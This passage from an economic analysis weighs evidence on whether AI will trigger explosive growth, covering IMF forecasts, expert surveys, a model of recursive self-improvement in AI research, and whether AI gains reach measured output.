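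AI already affects these figures. Investment in AI infrastructure is offsetting much of the damage from an oil shock caused by war in the Middle East, and countries that supply the hardware have gained most. The IMF describes the world economy as neither simply slowing nor accelerating, according to *IMF raises 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1%* by KBC, Kenya's public broadcaster. Growth is shifting between countries depending on their exposure to the war and to demand for AI.

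An investment boom is weak evidence that a new growth mode has begun, because building data centres raises output even if the finished computers do nothing useful. Hou Xintong (2026) reports in Yicai's *IMF: Global growth lowered to 3.1%, inflation risks rekindled* that the IMF treats AI's effect so far as a boost to demand. It is not yet clear whether AI will also raise productivity enough to increase what the economy can supply. The IMF's forecast lists a reassessment of AI's profitability among the main risks to growth.

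Economists expect AI to speed up growth, but not to cause a transition to a new growth mode. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a working paper on the United States, compares academic economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the general public. The median respondent in every group expects annual growth of 2.5 percent, above the usual official and private forecasts of 2.0 percent for the medium run and 1.7 percent for the long run.

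When asked to assume rapid progress, with AI surpassing people at many cognitive and physical tasks, experts expected US growth of around 4 percent a year. Wladawsky-Berger (2026) gives the economists' forecasts as 3.3 percent in 2030 and 3.5 percent in 2050. Growth at those rates would make the US economy about 25 percent larger by mid-century than growth of 2.5 percent would, but it is far below 30 percent a year.

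These are medians, so they reveal little about how likely the respondents thought an extreme outcome was. They are also somewhat dated, since the survey ran from mid-October 2025 to the end of February 2026, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the same study. The survey covered 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public. Still, the experts disagreed mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and faster progress in AI since then would not settle that.

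Because the baseline counts doublings, even modestly faster growth would raise its forecast. If AI increased world growth from 3.1 to 4.6 percent a year, the forecast chance of a transition in the next fifty years would rise from 15 to 21 percent.

### Feedback within AI research

The strongest new evidence for an approaching transition is that AI has begun to speed up research on AI. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask when this would make progress accelerate even if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stayed fixed. Better algorithms produce more capable AI, which helps to find still better algorithms. Acceleration sustains itself if a 1 percent improvement in algorithms leads, through this loop, to more than a 1 percent increase in the rate of further improvement. The same kind of condition separates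 hyperbolic from exponential growth in the whole economy.

For a rough calculation, they multiply three quantities:

return to research × effect of capability on research × effect of algorithms on capability > 1

They put the first at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort both seem to have tripled each year. They put the third at about 6.5, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI benchmarks into one score. The second must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra point on the index must raise the productivity of AI research by more than about 15 percent. One point is the gap between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and its successor, Opus 4.8.

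The actual effect appears to be smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Studies at that time had found no clear benefit from AI in software engineering, but Anthropic's staff have since reported becoming about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, though Cunningham and colleagues think the staff probably overestimated their gain. A survey of technical workers by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. The upper figure gives about 4 percent per point.

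The conclusion that the loop is too weak depends on uncertain estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency and research effort are growing. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research effort still only tripled, the return to research would be about 2.1, and the threshold would fall to roughly 7 percent, below the 9 percent estimate. But research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding by AI grew a hundredfold in six months. Faster growth in research effort would lower the return to research and raise the threshold.

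The effect of each new point also seems to be increasing, so a loop that is too weak now could become strong enough later. But the acceleration might not last. Suppose that training an AI system involves two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process no longer needs any computing power, overall efficiency only doubles, and progress then depends on the other process. Shortages of computing power or good data, or political opposition, could also stop the loop. In the first three months of 2026, local resistance led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects.

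### Whether the gains reach final output

A fast feedback loop in AI research may not make the world economy grow faster. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which help to produce ordinary goods and services. AI may advance fastest where a computer can check the answer, as in programming and mathematics, and more slowly in messier work. Progress in algorithms could then accelerate without broad capabilities or economic output accelerating too. But this separation might not last, because a narrow system might discover a way of learning that works everywhere.

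In a survey of more than 5,000 executives cited by Cunningham and colleagues, nine in ten said AI had not changed their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent and output by 0.8 percent over the next three years. That output gain is less than 0.3 percentage points a year, which would be hard to distinguish from the usual fluctuations in world growth.

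Output statistics may miss some of the benefit of AI, because people appear to value chatbots at much more than they pay for them and the statistics largely ignore the difference. But evidence from earlier free services suggests that the gap is modest. By one estimate that Erdil and Besiroglu cite, counting free online content would have added only about 0.03 percentage points a year to US growth between 1995 and 2014. Growth of 30 percent a year would be obvious even if the errors were much larger.

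The evidence about AI has therefore become far stronger since Erdil wrote, while the evidence about growth has hardly changed. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80 percent chance that AI able to do nearly all human work will arrive within two doublings. If explosive growth would follow half the time, as Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate for the century suggests, the chance of a transition caused by AI is 40 percent. Their lower limit of 20 percent would make it 16 percent, barely above the baseline. Ignoring other causes, a median of two doublings would require at least a 62.5 percent chance that such AI leads to explosive growth within those two doublings.
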